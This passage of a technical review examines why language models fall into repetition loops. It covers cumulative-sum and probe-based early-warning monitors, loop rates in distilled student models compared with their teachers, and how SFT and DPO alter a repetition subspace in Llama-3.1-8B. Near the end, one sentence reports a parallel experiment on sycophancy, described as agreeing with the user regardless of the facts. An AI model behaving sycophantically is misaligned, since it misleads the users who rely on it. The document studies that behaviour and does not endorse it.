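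Xie and colleagues' data give some evidence of how persistent repetition is. Under greedy decoding, 82% to 98% of the 7-billion-parameter model's chunks after the start of such a run were near-duplicates. At temperature 0.6, the share was 14% to 77%, depending on the test set, so the model often stopped repeating without intervention. Some texts also looped again after the software cut and restarted them. An attractor would produce this kind of return, but they don't report how often it happened or whether the text returned to the same loop.

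### Sentences that circle before they repeat

To look for earlier signs, Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer states in each sentence of a looping text, then used a standard algorithm to sort these averages into 200 clusters. This turned the text into a sequence of cluster numbers. In the loops they plotted, the sequence began to cycle well before any sentence repeated verbatim. Sentences in the same cluster differed in wording but served a similar purpose, such as "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

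These cycles are the basis for their claim of a "semantic attractor". They meet the easiest test for an attractor, since the states recur, at least coarsely. But a model that correctly works through thirty cases of a puzzle would also cycle through sentences that assume something, check it and reject it. Running the same analysis on long, successful solutions would show whether the cycling is specific to loops.

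The vocabulary also changes. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping texts with 50 normal ones and counted words such as "But" and "Wait", which tend to open a new attempt. These words were most frequent just before the verbatim repetition started, where they also received an unusually large share of the model's attention.

### The cumulative-sum alarm

A single "Wait" is no reason to stop a model, so Duan and colleagues built an alarm that accumulates evidence over many sentences. Their linear classifier gives sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher the more its average state resembles those in a loop. The alarm keeps a running sum

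$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r),$$

which starts at zero. The constant $r$ is the average score in normal text, so above-average scores raise the sum and below-average scores lower it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the sum has exceeded a threshold $h$ for $p$ sentences in a row. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

Here are six invented scores, with $r = 0.5$, $h = 2$ and $p = 2$.

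| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Score minus 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Running sum | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

The high score at sentence 2 isn't enough to trigger the alarm. The sum first passes 2 at sentence 5 and is still above it at sentence 6, where the alarm goes off. If the text starts to repeat verbatim at sentence 40, the lead time is 34 sentences.

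Duan and colleagues tested the alarm on statement loops from eight reasoning models under greedy decoding. Half of the texts in each test looped. The alarm went off before the verbatim repetition in 64% to 76% of the looping texts, depending on the model, but also in 24% to 34% of the normal ones. The early alarms came an average of 37 to 51 sentences, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, before the repetition. Without the requirement of several sentences in a row, the alarm caught 72% to 86% of the loops, but the false alarm rate rose to 40% to 62%.

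An early alarm can help a model finish its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished in 88% of texts when an instruction to conclude was inserted at the alarm, compared with 80% when it was inserted after three repetitions.

The false-alarm rates are puzzlingly high. Duan and colleagues describe a threshold of 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum in a set of normal texts, and they calibrated it on 50 such texts. A new text of the same kind would exceed even the highest of those 50 sums only about 2% of the time (1 in 51), but the actual rates are more than ten times that. Either the test texts differed from the calibration texts, or the threshold used was lower than the one described.

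False alarms can also be counted as early detections, because the scoring credits any alarm before the onset, however early. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the alarm caught 76% of loops and went off in 28% of normal texts. If it also went off for unrelated reasons in 28% of the looping texts before their onset, more than a third of its apparent successes would be due to chance.

In real use, loops are much rarer than in these tests. Suppose that 5% of runs loop and that the alarm performs as it did for the 14-billion-parameter model. Of 1,000 runs, 50 loop, and the alarm catches 38 of them in time. It also goes off in 266 (28%) of the other 950 runs. That makes 304 alarms, of which 38, or one in eight, are right. In the balanced test, with equal numbers of looping and normal texts, 73% of the alarms would have been right. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4% for half of the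 alarms to be right at a loop rate of 5%.

### Warning at a fixed false-alarm rate

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues proposed a stricter way to test such alarms in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026). Researchers usually evaluate monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. If each response is given the score of its highest-scoring token, AUROC doesn't measure when the monitor reacts.

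They showed that a monitor can have a high AUROC without giving early warning. A rule that flags only the last token of a response that has reached the length limit had an AUROC above 0.998 for all three models, even though the response has already ended by then. They also shuffled the token scores of three working monitors within each response, which leaves the highest score and the AUROC unchanged. The share of loops with an alarm before the onset rose from between 24% and 43% to about 95%. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the share fell to 1% or 2%.

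In their protocol, PREWARN, the researchers first choose the monitor's threshold on validation data so that at most a set share of normal responses, usually 5%, trigger an alarm. They then run the monitor on new responses with the same threshold. Finally, they compare the first alarm in each looping response with where a reader marked the start of the loop. An alarm counts as early if it comes at any point before that start. For comparison, they also calculate how often alarms at random positions would be early at the same false-alarm limit.

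They applied the protocol to Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three instruction-tuned models without special reasoning training. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, read the responses that reached the limit and marked where each loop began. People then checked all the responses in the test data that had reached the limit. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops and kept the marked onset in 74% to 92% of the confirmed loops, depending on the model.

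The onset is the first token of the *first* copy, when no one could yet know that the text would repeat. In the harbour text, that would be token 201 at the latest, whereas Hiraoka and Inui's rule gives token 213. A reader might put the onset earlier, at token 121, where the text stops adding anything new. The instructions to Claude defined a loop as repetition of a phrase, sentence or pattern without progress, and such repetition need not be verbatim.

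The main monitor was a linear probe, a classifier that reads the hidden state in one layer at each token. The researchers trained it to respond from 256 tokens before the onset. They compared it with simple rules that need no training and use only the output:

- the share of recent tokens, or of short token sequences, that repeat earlier ones
- the number of times the latest sequence has already occurred
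- the model's average uncertainty over recent tokens
- the length of the response

They chose the settings and thresholds of these rules the same way as the probe's. The table shows how many of the first alarms in looping responses came before the onset.

| Model | Responses that loop | Probe | Best simple rule | Random alarms | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 3.2% | 66% | 30% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
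| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 59% | 36% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral-7B | 8.6% | 26% | 20% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

The probe raised an alarm at some point in at least 99% of the loops in every model. In Apertus and Llama, the alarm usually came before the loop began, while no simple rule did much better than random alarms. In Mistral, the probe mainly detected loops that had already begun. The share of tokens it flagged in Mistral didn't rise as the loop approached, so that model may give little or no linear signal until the loop begins.

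De Negri and colleagues also trained a more powerful probe by adjusting a second copy of the model's lower layers. It flagged more than twice as many of the 256 tokens before the onset, but many of the extra flags came long before that window. The share of loops with an early alarm rose only modestly, to at most 72% in Apertus, 66% in Llama and 39% in Mistral.

The low false-alarm rate makes the warnings much more reliable than those in the earlier calculation. Of 1,000 Llama responses, 78 would loop, and the simpler probe would warn of about 46 of them in advance. It would also give a false warning in about 50 normal responses, so roughly half of its warnings would be right. For Apertus, where loops are rarer, about 28% of the warnings would be right.

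However, the early signal is not robust. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the median first alarm came after the onset in all three models. On competitive programming and medical problems, which the probe hadn't seen in training, its share of early alarms fell to 20% in Llama and 12% in Mistral. It was 46% in Apertus, but based on only 24 loops.

Response length may explain part of the probes' success. In Apertus and Llama, most loops begin after a normal response would have ended, and the probes flagged more tokens in long normal responses than in short ones. A probe that partly tracks how long the model has been writing would therefore appear to predict loops. Comparing each looping response with a normal one that is still running at the same token position would control for length.

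### Earlier than the text, or earlier than a detector?

The lead times in Duan and colleagues' tests, 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, are roughly ten times the 137 to 172 tokens for the simpler probe in Apertus and Llama. The models and tasks differ, and Duan and colleagues' figures are averages over early alarms only, while the probe's are medians over all alarms. The definition of onset probably matters a great deal too. Duan and colleagues measured the lead up to the start of verbatim repetition. If the model had already been restating the same doubts for 1,500 tokens by then, a person reading along could have raised the alarm at the same time, and theirs was early only compared with a program that looks for exact copies.

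Duan and colleagues' explanation of the signal supports this objection. They attribute the change in the hidden states to a surge in sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait", and anyone can count those in the text. They didn't compare their alarm with such a count.

Zhang and colleagues, who shifted reasoning models' attention back toward its normal pattern, also report an early signal. Their score is based on attention to the prompt and to the text written so far, and it crosses confidence thresholds of up to 70% before the recorded onset of repetition. This evidence has the same weakness, because a model may already be restating itself in new words, and attending less to the prompt, before any verbatim loop begins. As De Negri and colleagues point out, the result is also an average over responses, and the prompts were chosen to induce loops.

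In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues plotted the model's path token by token on a two-dimensional map of its activations, shaded by whether nearby states are more typical of repetitive or normal text. In several of their nine examples, the path began to move toward the repetitive region during the first copy of the sentence that would later repeat. Their detector marks the onset of repetition only at the second copy.

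No sentence has repeated at that point, so copying can't explain the shift. This fits Mahaut and Franzon's finding that models are confident from the first cycle of a natural loop. But the warning would be short, at most twelve tokens for the harbour sentence. Under De Negri and colleagues' definition, the loop begins with the first copy, so the shift wouldn't count as a warning. All nine texts went on to loop, so the plots can't show how often ordinary text moves toward the same region and comes back.

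De Negri and colleagues' results are the best answer to the objection so far, because a reader, not a string search, determined when each loop began. But their simple rules count repeated tokens and measure confidence, so they can't detect a paraphrase. Counts of repeated tokens also seem to give some warning, evidently because some responses that end in a loop are more repetitive than usual long before it starts. With false alarms limited to 10%, a rule that counts repeated tokens over a long stretch of text went off before 53% of Llama's loops, compared with 37% for random alarms and 72% for the probe.

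Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, made a similar comparison much earlier in the generated text. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and tried to predict which runs would fail to finish within 10,000 tokens. About 38% failed, though not necessarily because of a loop. They applied a linear probe to the hidden states at nine points between tokens 50 and 300, and compared it with a baseline that used seven features of the output, including entropy and the share of repeated token pairs and triples.

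The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 and the baseline's from 0.53 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored higher at eight of the nine points, and by 0.035 on average over all nine, but the difference could be chance ($p = 0.063$). Even a real advantage might only reflect how hard the problem is. AIME problems get harder from number 1 to 15, and in an earlier run of the same problems, the correlation between problem number and whether the model finished had a magnitude of 0.43. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, so the problem number alone would predict failure better than the probe.

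A decisive comparison needs a text-only monitor that tracks content. The generating model computes its hidden states from the text, so in principle they contain nothing that the text lacks, but they could make it easier to predict what that model will do next. Researchers could test this by training two probes on the same responses with the same false-alarm limit. One probe would use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, and the other would use the hidden states of a different model of similar size that processes the text as it is generated. People would mark where the content stops advancing, even if the wording still changes.

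If both probes gave equally early warnings, the signal would be in the content of the text, and any good model reading it could detect the signal. If the probe on the writing model's own states gave earlier warnings, those states would contain information about the approaching loop that another model misses when it reads the text. An easier first check would be Xie and colleagues' text-embedding comparison, with a lower similarity threshold so that it catches paraphrases.

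Even if the writer's states clearly gave the better warning, that wouldn't show that the model had entered a basin when the alarm went off. To test this, one could stop the model at the alarm, generate 100 continuations from the same text at the original temperature, and count how many loop, then repeat the test from earlier points. If 5 of 100 continuations looped from a point 300 tokens before the onset and 90 of 100 looped from the alarm, a loop would have become likely somewhere between those points, before the repetition was visible. If the count stayed near 5 until the first copy was complete, there would have been little to warn of before then.

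## Small student models that loop far more than their teacher

Whether a passage leads into a loop also depends on which model continues it. The clearest comparisons come from distillation, in which a small model (the student) trains on reasoning written by a larger one (the teacher). In December 2025, Pipis and colleagues showed that students can loop many times more often than their teachers, which means that these students learned their teachers' behaviour imperfectly.

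### Loop rates by size

Nine open reasoning models each generated 20 responses to each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. All nine looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3 looped in 30% at 1.5 billion and 10% at 7 billion, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. On 198 graduate-level science questions, smaller models also looped more than larger ones, and students looped more than their teachers.

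The greedy figures rest on less independent data than 20 responses would normally provide, because repeated greedy runs differ only because of rounding. But gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 60 independent problems.

Size can't be the only cause. QwQ-32B looped in 4% of responses, while the largest distilledWen, with the same number of parameters, looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less than that distilled Qwen, which is about twenty times larger. Both OpenThinker3 students are smaller than their teacher, QwQ, so comparing them with it mixes the effect of size with that of distillation. A student the same size as QwQ would separate the two.

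Most models looped more on hard problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest and five easiest from each of the four contest papers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

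### How an easy step overtakes the right one

Pipis and colleagues blame the loops on errors in what the student learned, and propose two ways these errors cause looping. In the first, the student can take either an easy step, such as restating a known fact, or a hard step that advances the solution.

Suppose that $n$ kinds of situation are equally common in the training data, each with its own correct next step, $a_1$ to $a_n$. In every situation, the teacher takes the easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$ and the correct step with probability $1-p$. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. The proposition states that standard training, which maximizes the likelihood of the teacher's text, then leads to

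$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

To prove this, write down the student's average loss:

$$\ell = -p \ln q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i.$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss, so every step must offer the same gain per unit of added probability. Calling this gain $\mu$ gives

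$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \mu, \qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu.$$

Hence $q_0 = p/\mu$ and $q_i = (1-p)/(n\mu)$. The probabilities sum to $1/\mu$, which must equal 1, so $\mu = 1$, which gives the stated probabilities. The loss is convex, so this is the only minimum.

With $p = 0.3$ and five indistinguishable correct steps, the student assigns 0.3 to the easy step and splits the remaining 0.7 among the correct ones, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step from the student, although it would take the correct step from the teacher, which assigns that step 0.7. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the student takes it again. Three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this, since each would get only about 0.23.

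Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. The argument assumes that the student is just as uncertain when it returns to the same situation. But a transformer also has its earlier visits in context, which could help it choose differently, so the team tested whether the loop would occur.

### A walk with one hard turn

The test uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead outward from a central root, plus a start node connected to the root. The goal is the end of one path. The model reads the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, then writes a walk from start to goal. In the training walks, each step moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard step is at the root, where the model has to work out which path ends at the goal.

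Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on two million such walks. With five paths of four steps each, it never learned the correct turn. Under greedy decoding, it mostly shuttled between the start and the root and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although picking a path at random would have reached it in 20%. With paths of two steps, the same network learned the turn, reached the goal almost every time and didn't loop.

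They then trained networks of three sizes on a version of the two-step task with more node labels.

| Layers | Parameters | Average returns from root to start | Average probability of jumping back at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 million | 53.0 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 10.4 | 0.472 |
| 12 | 85 million | 0 | 0.286 |

This is cleaner evidence for an effect of size than the AIME results, because the training data were the same. But the last column doesn't fit the proposition, under which every network should jump back with probability 0.3. The small networks also overestimated the probability of the easy step. Long loops count more heavily in these averages, but with each walk weighted equally, the averages for the two smaller networks are still 0.53 and 0.36.

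### Why warmer sampling leaves long answers

Raising the temperature can help the student leave the loop because it takes the easy step less often. If the easy step has a probability of 0.3 and each of five others has 0.14, the student samples the easy step 90% of the time at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. But even at temperature 1 the correct step has a probability of only 0.14, so the student needs many attempts to find it.

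The drawback appears in a variant of the four-step task, where the training walks sometimes explored a wrong path and took the correct one at the root with probability 0.5. At temperature 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and only 72% reached the goal within the length limit. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students had largely stopped looping on AIME at high temperatures, but they still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B.

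The same variant shows that a loop can start without self-reinforcement. The model's probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 however often it had already done so, yet greedy decoding still looped. When one training walk in a thousand went back and forth endlessly between start and root, the probability instead climbed toward 1 as the loop continued. A very small amount of repetitive training text can therefore make loops self-reinforcing.

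### Making the same mistake again

The second proposed cause doesn't require a hard step. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and returned to the root whenever they reached a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by about 0.05 in either direction, and the errors tended to be the same on every visit to the root.

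Greedy decoding turned these small errors into loops. On average, the model went down its most visited path 11.8 times, and it reached the goal in 44% of cases. Its top choice matched the one from the previous visit 80% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the choice had changed at random between visits. Its second choice matched 60% of the time. Greedy decoding doesn't take the second choice, so the model wasn't merely copying its earlier moves.

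At temperature 1, these small errors hardly mattered. The walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 tokens against 29.9), and about 99% reached the goal. Changing the training walks also eliminated the greedy loops. In the changed walks, once a path had been tried, the probability of taking it at later visits dropped by 0.1, which taught the model to try something new.

### Student and teacher continue the same text

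To look for these mechanisms in real models, Pipis and colleagues cut off two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping responses and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue them. One was the response about sorting letters into words. When it was cut off at the start of its final loop, all five of the student's greedy continuations looped, while all five of the teacher's made progress. GPT-5, as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations sampled at temperature 0.7, but in only 1 of the student's 50.

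The other response, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, repeated the same mistake several times before it got stuck on "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no". From there, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations fell into the same loop as the student's. At temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations still made progress, compared with 10 of the student's 50.

The first text was in a loop's basin for the student but not for the teacher, and the second was in one for both. Two texts are too few to show that students generally have larger basins. Cutting many responses at regular intervals and comparing where each model starts to loop would test this directly.

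### Why another benchmark found no effect of size

On LoopBench, Duan and colleagues found "no significant correlation" between looping and either model size or distillation. But in their results at temperature 0.1, larger models loop less in one model family, and the pattern is mixed in another.

| Family | Kind of loop | 7 or 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from R1 | statement | 61% | 45% | 45% |
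| Qwen distilled from R1 | numerical | 31% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | statement | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen3 | numerical | 25% | 30% | 33% |

The gap between families is much larger than the effect of size within either one, so pooling them hides the decline. LoopBench also covers no model below 7 billion parameters, whereas the largest drops on AIME came between 1.5 and 7 billion. Distillation evidently doesn't make frequent looping inevitable, since a newer 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 looped in 23% of responses, compared with 36% for Qwen3-8B.

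Looping also depends on the task. QwQ-32B hardly looped on AIME but looped on 46% of LoopBench problems, mostly in strings of digits. Larger models may be better at carrying a calculation far enough to produce a long string, and some of LoopBench's long strings are correct answers. This could explain why numerical loops became more common with size in Qwen3, though nobody has checked.

The definition of a loop changes the size of the gap between small and large models, but not its direction. If a loop means a 10-token span occurring ten times, the distilled Qwen models loop in 89% of AIME responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 64% at 32 billion. If it means a 30-token span occurring sixty times, the rates are 72% and 22%. Decoding settings probably matter too. Duan and colleagues used some randomness and a mild repetition penalty, and the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen looped on only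 5 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025. The 32-billion-parameter model looped on 3, but a difference of two responses is too small to show an effect of model size.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Within a family trained on the same data, larger models tend to get stuck in verbal loops less often, but differences in training can easily matter more than size.

### Repeating an answer or inventing one

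Fewer repetitions don't necessarily mean better answers. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested models by asking for 25 answers to trivia questions that had at most 15, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger ones invented more. The shift remained when the prompt didn't ask for a fixed number of answers. As the models grew, the average number of repeated answers fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

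Longer pretraining and instruction tuning had a similar effect, as did raising a single model's temperature. Within a list, models typically gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. Ivgi and colleagues interpret repetition as the simplest of several fallbacks for a model that lacks the knowledge to continue. This fits the idea that a loop is the easy step, and suggests that a larger model may avoid it by finding another wrong step. However, they counted every repeated answer, so their figures measure a tendency to repeat rather than endless loops.

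### Loop rates in models from 2026

Small models can now avoid most loops. In its announcement of *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a reasoning model with 1.2 billion parameters, Liquid AI reports a loop rate of 15.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.36% after further training that discouraged loops. The prompts were meant to represent ordinary use, so these rates aren't comparable with those on AIME or LoopBench.

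Larger models still loop on some tasks. In the list-writing tests of *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, the largest of the four Gemma 4 models looped about as often as the smallest. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the largest model looped in five of eight attempts with written reasoning on, but in none with it off. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Each went through a training stage meant to reduce loops, which used examples of that model's own looping output.

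### Hidden states across sizes

All of these rates come from counting repetitions in text, so they don't show what happens to the hidden states. A loop rate also combines how often a model enters a loop with how long it stays there. The AIME counts give limited evidence about how long loops last. Of the distilled Qwen responses in which a 30-token span occurred twenty times, the share that reached sixty was 95% at 1.5 billion parameters, 84% at 7 billion and 59% at 32 billion. The larger models may escape from loops more often, or their loops may be longer, since a cycle of more than 500 tokens can't repeat sixty times within the 30,000-token limit.

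Measurements inside the models are scarcer. The two models in which Duan and colleagues saw near-identical states belong to different families. Their hidden-state alarm gave early warning of 74%, 76% and 72% of loops in the distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with false alarms in 24%, 28% and 30% of normal texts. The change before a loop seems about equally detectable at all three sizes. But each model had its own classifier, so the results don't show whether the change was equally large or whether the states contracted equally fast. Vera Zúñiga's census compares sizes within a family, but it concerns the two-token map, not hidden states during a loop.

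An experimenter could compare the distilled Qwen models directly by giving each the same looping text with one word changed in the latest copy, as in the test proposed for induction heads. The experimenter would scale the distances between each model's states by their usual distance in ordinary text. If the small models' states converged no faster and returned no more often than the larger models' states, the small models' higher loop rates would come from entering loops more easily, as the account based on easy steps suggests, rather than from stronger attraction once inside.

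## One base model before and after post-training

Student and teacher models differ in size and training data as well as in how often they loop. A cleaner comparison trains copies of one model in different ways and looks at what changes inside. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues did this with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to predict text. They trained some copies to repeat themselves more and others less.

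They used two methods of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other, while discouraging the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of its starting version. Here each pair had a repetitive answer and a repaired one, which a larger model had continued from the end of the first copy of the repeated passage. Training the model to imitate or prefer the repaired answers should reduce repetition, and doing the same with the repetitive ones should increase it.

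### From 458,752 units to 26

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feed-forward units (the neurons of the earlier experiments) in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 458,752. To find those linked to repetition, Wang and colleagues fed 1,368 repetitive and 1,368 normal responses to each of 23 models. They averaged each unit's values over the repeated stretch and trained a linear classifier to recognize such stretches, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. Between 20 and 61 units per model kept a positive weight, including 26 in Llama-3.1-8B. Higher values of these units push the classifier toward predicting repetition. In an initial test on seven models, the classifier was right 96% to 99% of the time.

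The selected units don't vary independently, so the researchers looked for the directions along which they vary most and kept enough of them to cover 90% of the variance. This took 8 to 27 directions, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B it took nine, and the first covered 75% of the variance. Repetitive and normal text occupy different regions of the low-dimensional subspace that these directions span.

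However, the repetitive and normal responses came from different prompts, so some of the selected units may activate for the kind of text rather than for the repetition.

A unit can be very active without having much effect. Each unit has a fixed output vector, and it adds this vector, multiplied by its activation, to the layer's output. Suppose one unit has an activation of 2 and the output vector (1, 0), and another has an activation of 4 and the output vector (0, 0.25). They add (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer's output is (2, 1). The second unit is twice as active, but its addition is half as long. To measure a unit's contribution, Wang and colleagues define the share of the layer's output that its addition accounts for. In the example, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. A unit has a negative share if its addition points against the layer's output. But their experiments used a simpler measure,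 the length of the addition divided by the length of the output, which is always positive and so can't show whether the addition points with the output or against it.

### Steering along the subspace

To test whether the subspace affects repetition, the researchers changed the part of the units' activity that lies in it. At strength 1 they doubled this part, at −1 they removed it, and at −2 they reversed it. Increasing the strength from −2 to 2 raised the repetition score in all 23 models, by 0.119 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose most in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, from 0.32 to 0.84. Perplexity on the generated text typically changed little, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the rise. Scaling the units selected by contribution also raised the score in every model, but by only 0.029 on average.

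The effect was small in the base Llama-3.1-8B, the model that matters most here. Its score rose by 0.033 over the whole range. Wang and colleagues point out that the score started at about 0.91, which left little room to rise. But reversing the activity in the subspace still left it above 0.87, even though it had plenty of room to fall. Most of this model's tendency to repeat must therefore come from somewhere else. The paper lists random directions among its controls but gives no steering results for them, which matters because Hiraoka and Inui had found that activating random neurons can also cause loops. Like the damping of the cache, the steering stays on throughout, so it doesn't test for attraction.

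### How far training moves the subspace

To compare the subspace before and after training, Wang and colleagues use projector overlap. Two subspaces with $r$ dimensions each have $r$ principal angles $\theta_i$, which are the angles between their directions when these are paired off as closely as possible. The overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles,

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

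The overlap equals 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two lines in a plane that meet at 30 degrees have one principal angle, so their overlap is $\cos^2 30° = 0.75$. With more dimensions, different sets of principal angles can give the same overlap. Two four-dimensional subspaces have an overlap of 0.75 if all four angles are 30 degrees, or if three are 0 degrees and the fourth is 90 degrees.

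The table gives the results at the end of training. The last two columns show the probability the model assigned to repetitive answers and the share of three-character strings in its own output that repeated earlier ones.

| Training | Intended effect | Overlap with base | Mean angle | Probability of repetitive answers | Repetition in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | more repetition | 0.69 | 27.8° | 0.97 | 0.72 |
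| SFT | less repetition | 0.71 | 25.8° | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| DPO | more repetition | 0.96 | 3.6° | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| DPO | less repetition | 0.92 | 7.2° | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| SFT, then DPO | more repetition | 0.60 | 36.1° | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| SFT, then DPO | less repetition | 0.60 | 35.2° | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, whereas reward optimization, for which DPO stands in, mostly reweights it. They describe the probability of repetition as approximately

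$$p = \sigma(\beta^\top U^\top x + \tau),$$

where $x$ holds the activations of the selected units, the columns of $U$ span the subspace, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training can change $U$, which moves the subspace. It can also leave $U$ alone and change how often the model's states enter the repetitive region, or change $\beta$ and $\tau$, which determine how strongly those states affect the output. On this reading, SFT changes $U$ and DPO changes the rest. The same experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, gave a similar contrast, with overlaps of 0.77 and 0.80 after SFT and 0.94 after DPO.

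### Rotated directions or replaced units?

The angles in the table suggest that DPO replaced one or two of the subspace's directions and kept the rest, rather than moving the whole subspace. If a 25-dimensional subspace keeps 24 directions exactly and exchanges the last for a perpendicular one, the overlap is 24/25, or 0.96, and the mean angle is 90/25, or 3.6 degrees. Those are the values for DPO toward more repetition. Exchanging two directions gives 0.92 and 7.2 degrees, the values for DPO toward less repetition. If all the directions had tilted equally, an overlap of 0.96 would have required a mean angle of 11.5 degrees.

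The results after SFT fit the same pattern. An overlap of 0.69 means about 31% of the directions were exchanged, which predicts a mean angle of about 28 degrees.

The distances in the paper imply that these subspaces had between 22 and 25 dimensions, compared with nine in the survey of 23 models. With nearly one dimension per selected unit, each subspace depends almost entirely on which units were selected. The overlap therefore mainly measures how many of the same units the classifier selected after training, which was all but one or two after DPO and about 70% after SFT.

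Some of that turnover may be arbitrary. When two units carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slight change in the data can change which one it keeps. Selecting units twice from the untrained model, using different halves of the responses, would show how much overlap to expect when the model has not changed.

Another of the paper's measures suggests that SFT changed less than the overlap implies. Wang and colleagues projected the trained model's activations onto the base model's subspace and measured how well this separated repetitive from normal text. After SFT, the old subspace did 94% as well as the new one. The figure fell well below that, to 70%, only after SFT and DPO toward less repetition. So the old subspace is still connected with repetition after SFT, even if a classifier would now choose some other units.

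### A very light dose of DPO

DPO was also unlikely to change much, because its runs took only 60 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, while the SFT runs took 100 or 600 steps at $10^{-5}$. The learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far the weights can move, and this product was 33 or 200 times as large for SFT. Each run used a single random seed.

DPO had little effect on the generated text. Copies trained to repeat less scored 0.43 for repetition, slightly above the 0.40 of those trained to repeat more. Ordinary prose scores well above zero on this measure because strings such as "the" recur, and longer texts score higher. The paper gives no score for the base model's own output, so it's unclear whether either kind of DPO changed the output at all. The probabilities assigned to repetitive answers did differ in the intended direction, at 0.88 and 0.92 respectively.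 A model that has barely changed will keep its subspace whatever the training method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the DPO runs usually produced modest changes on every measure, and that their evidence better supports the claim that geometry is preserved than any particular account of what DPO changes instead.

DPO visibly affected the models that had already gone through SFT. Training toward more repetition raised the output's repetition score from 0.72 to 0.94. This was the one case where DPO clearly increased repetition, and the selected units changed too, with their overlap with the base model falling from 0.69 to 0.60. Training toward less repetition lowered the probability assigned to repetitive answers, but the output's repetition score still rose from 0.37 to 0.56.

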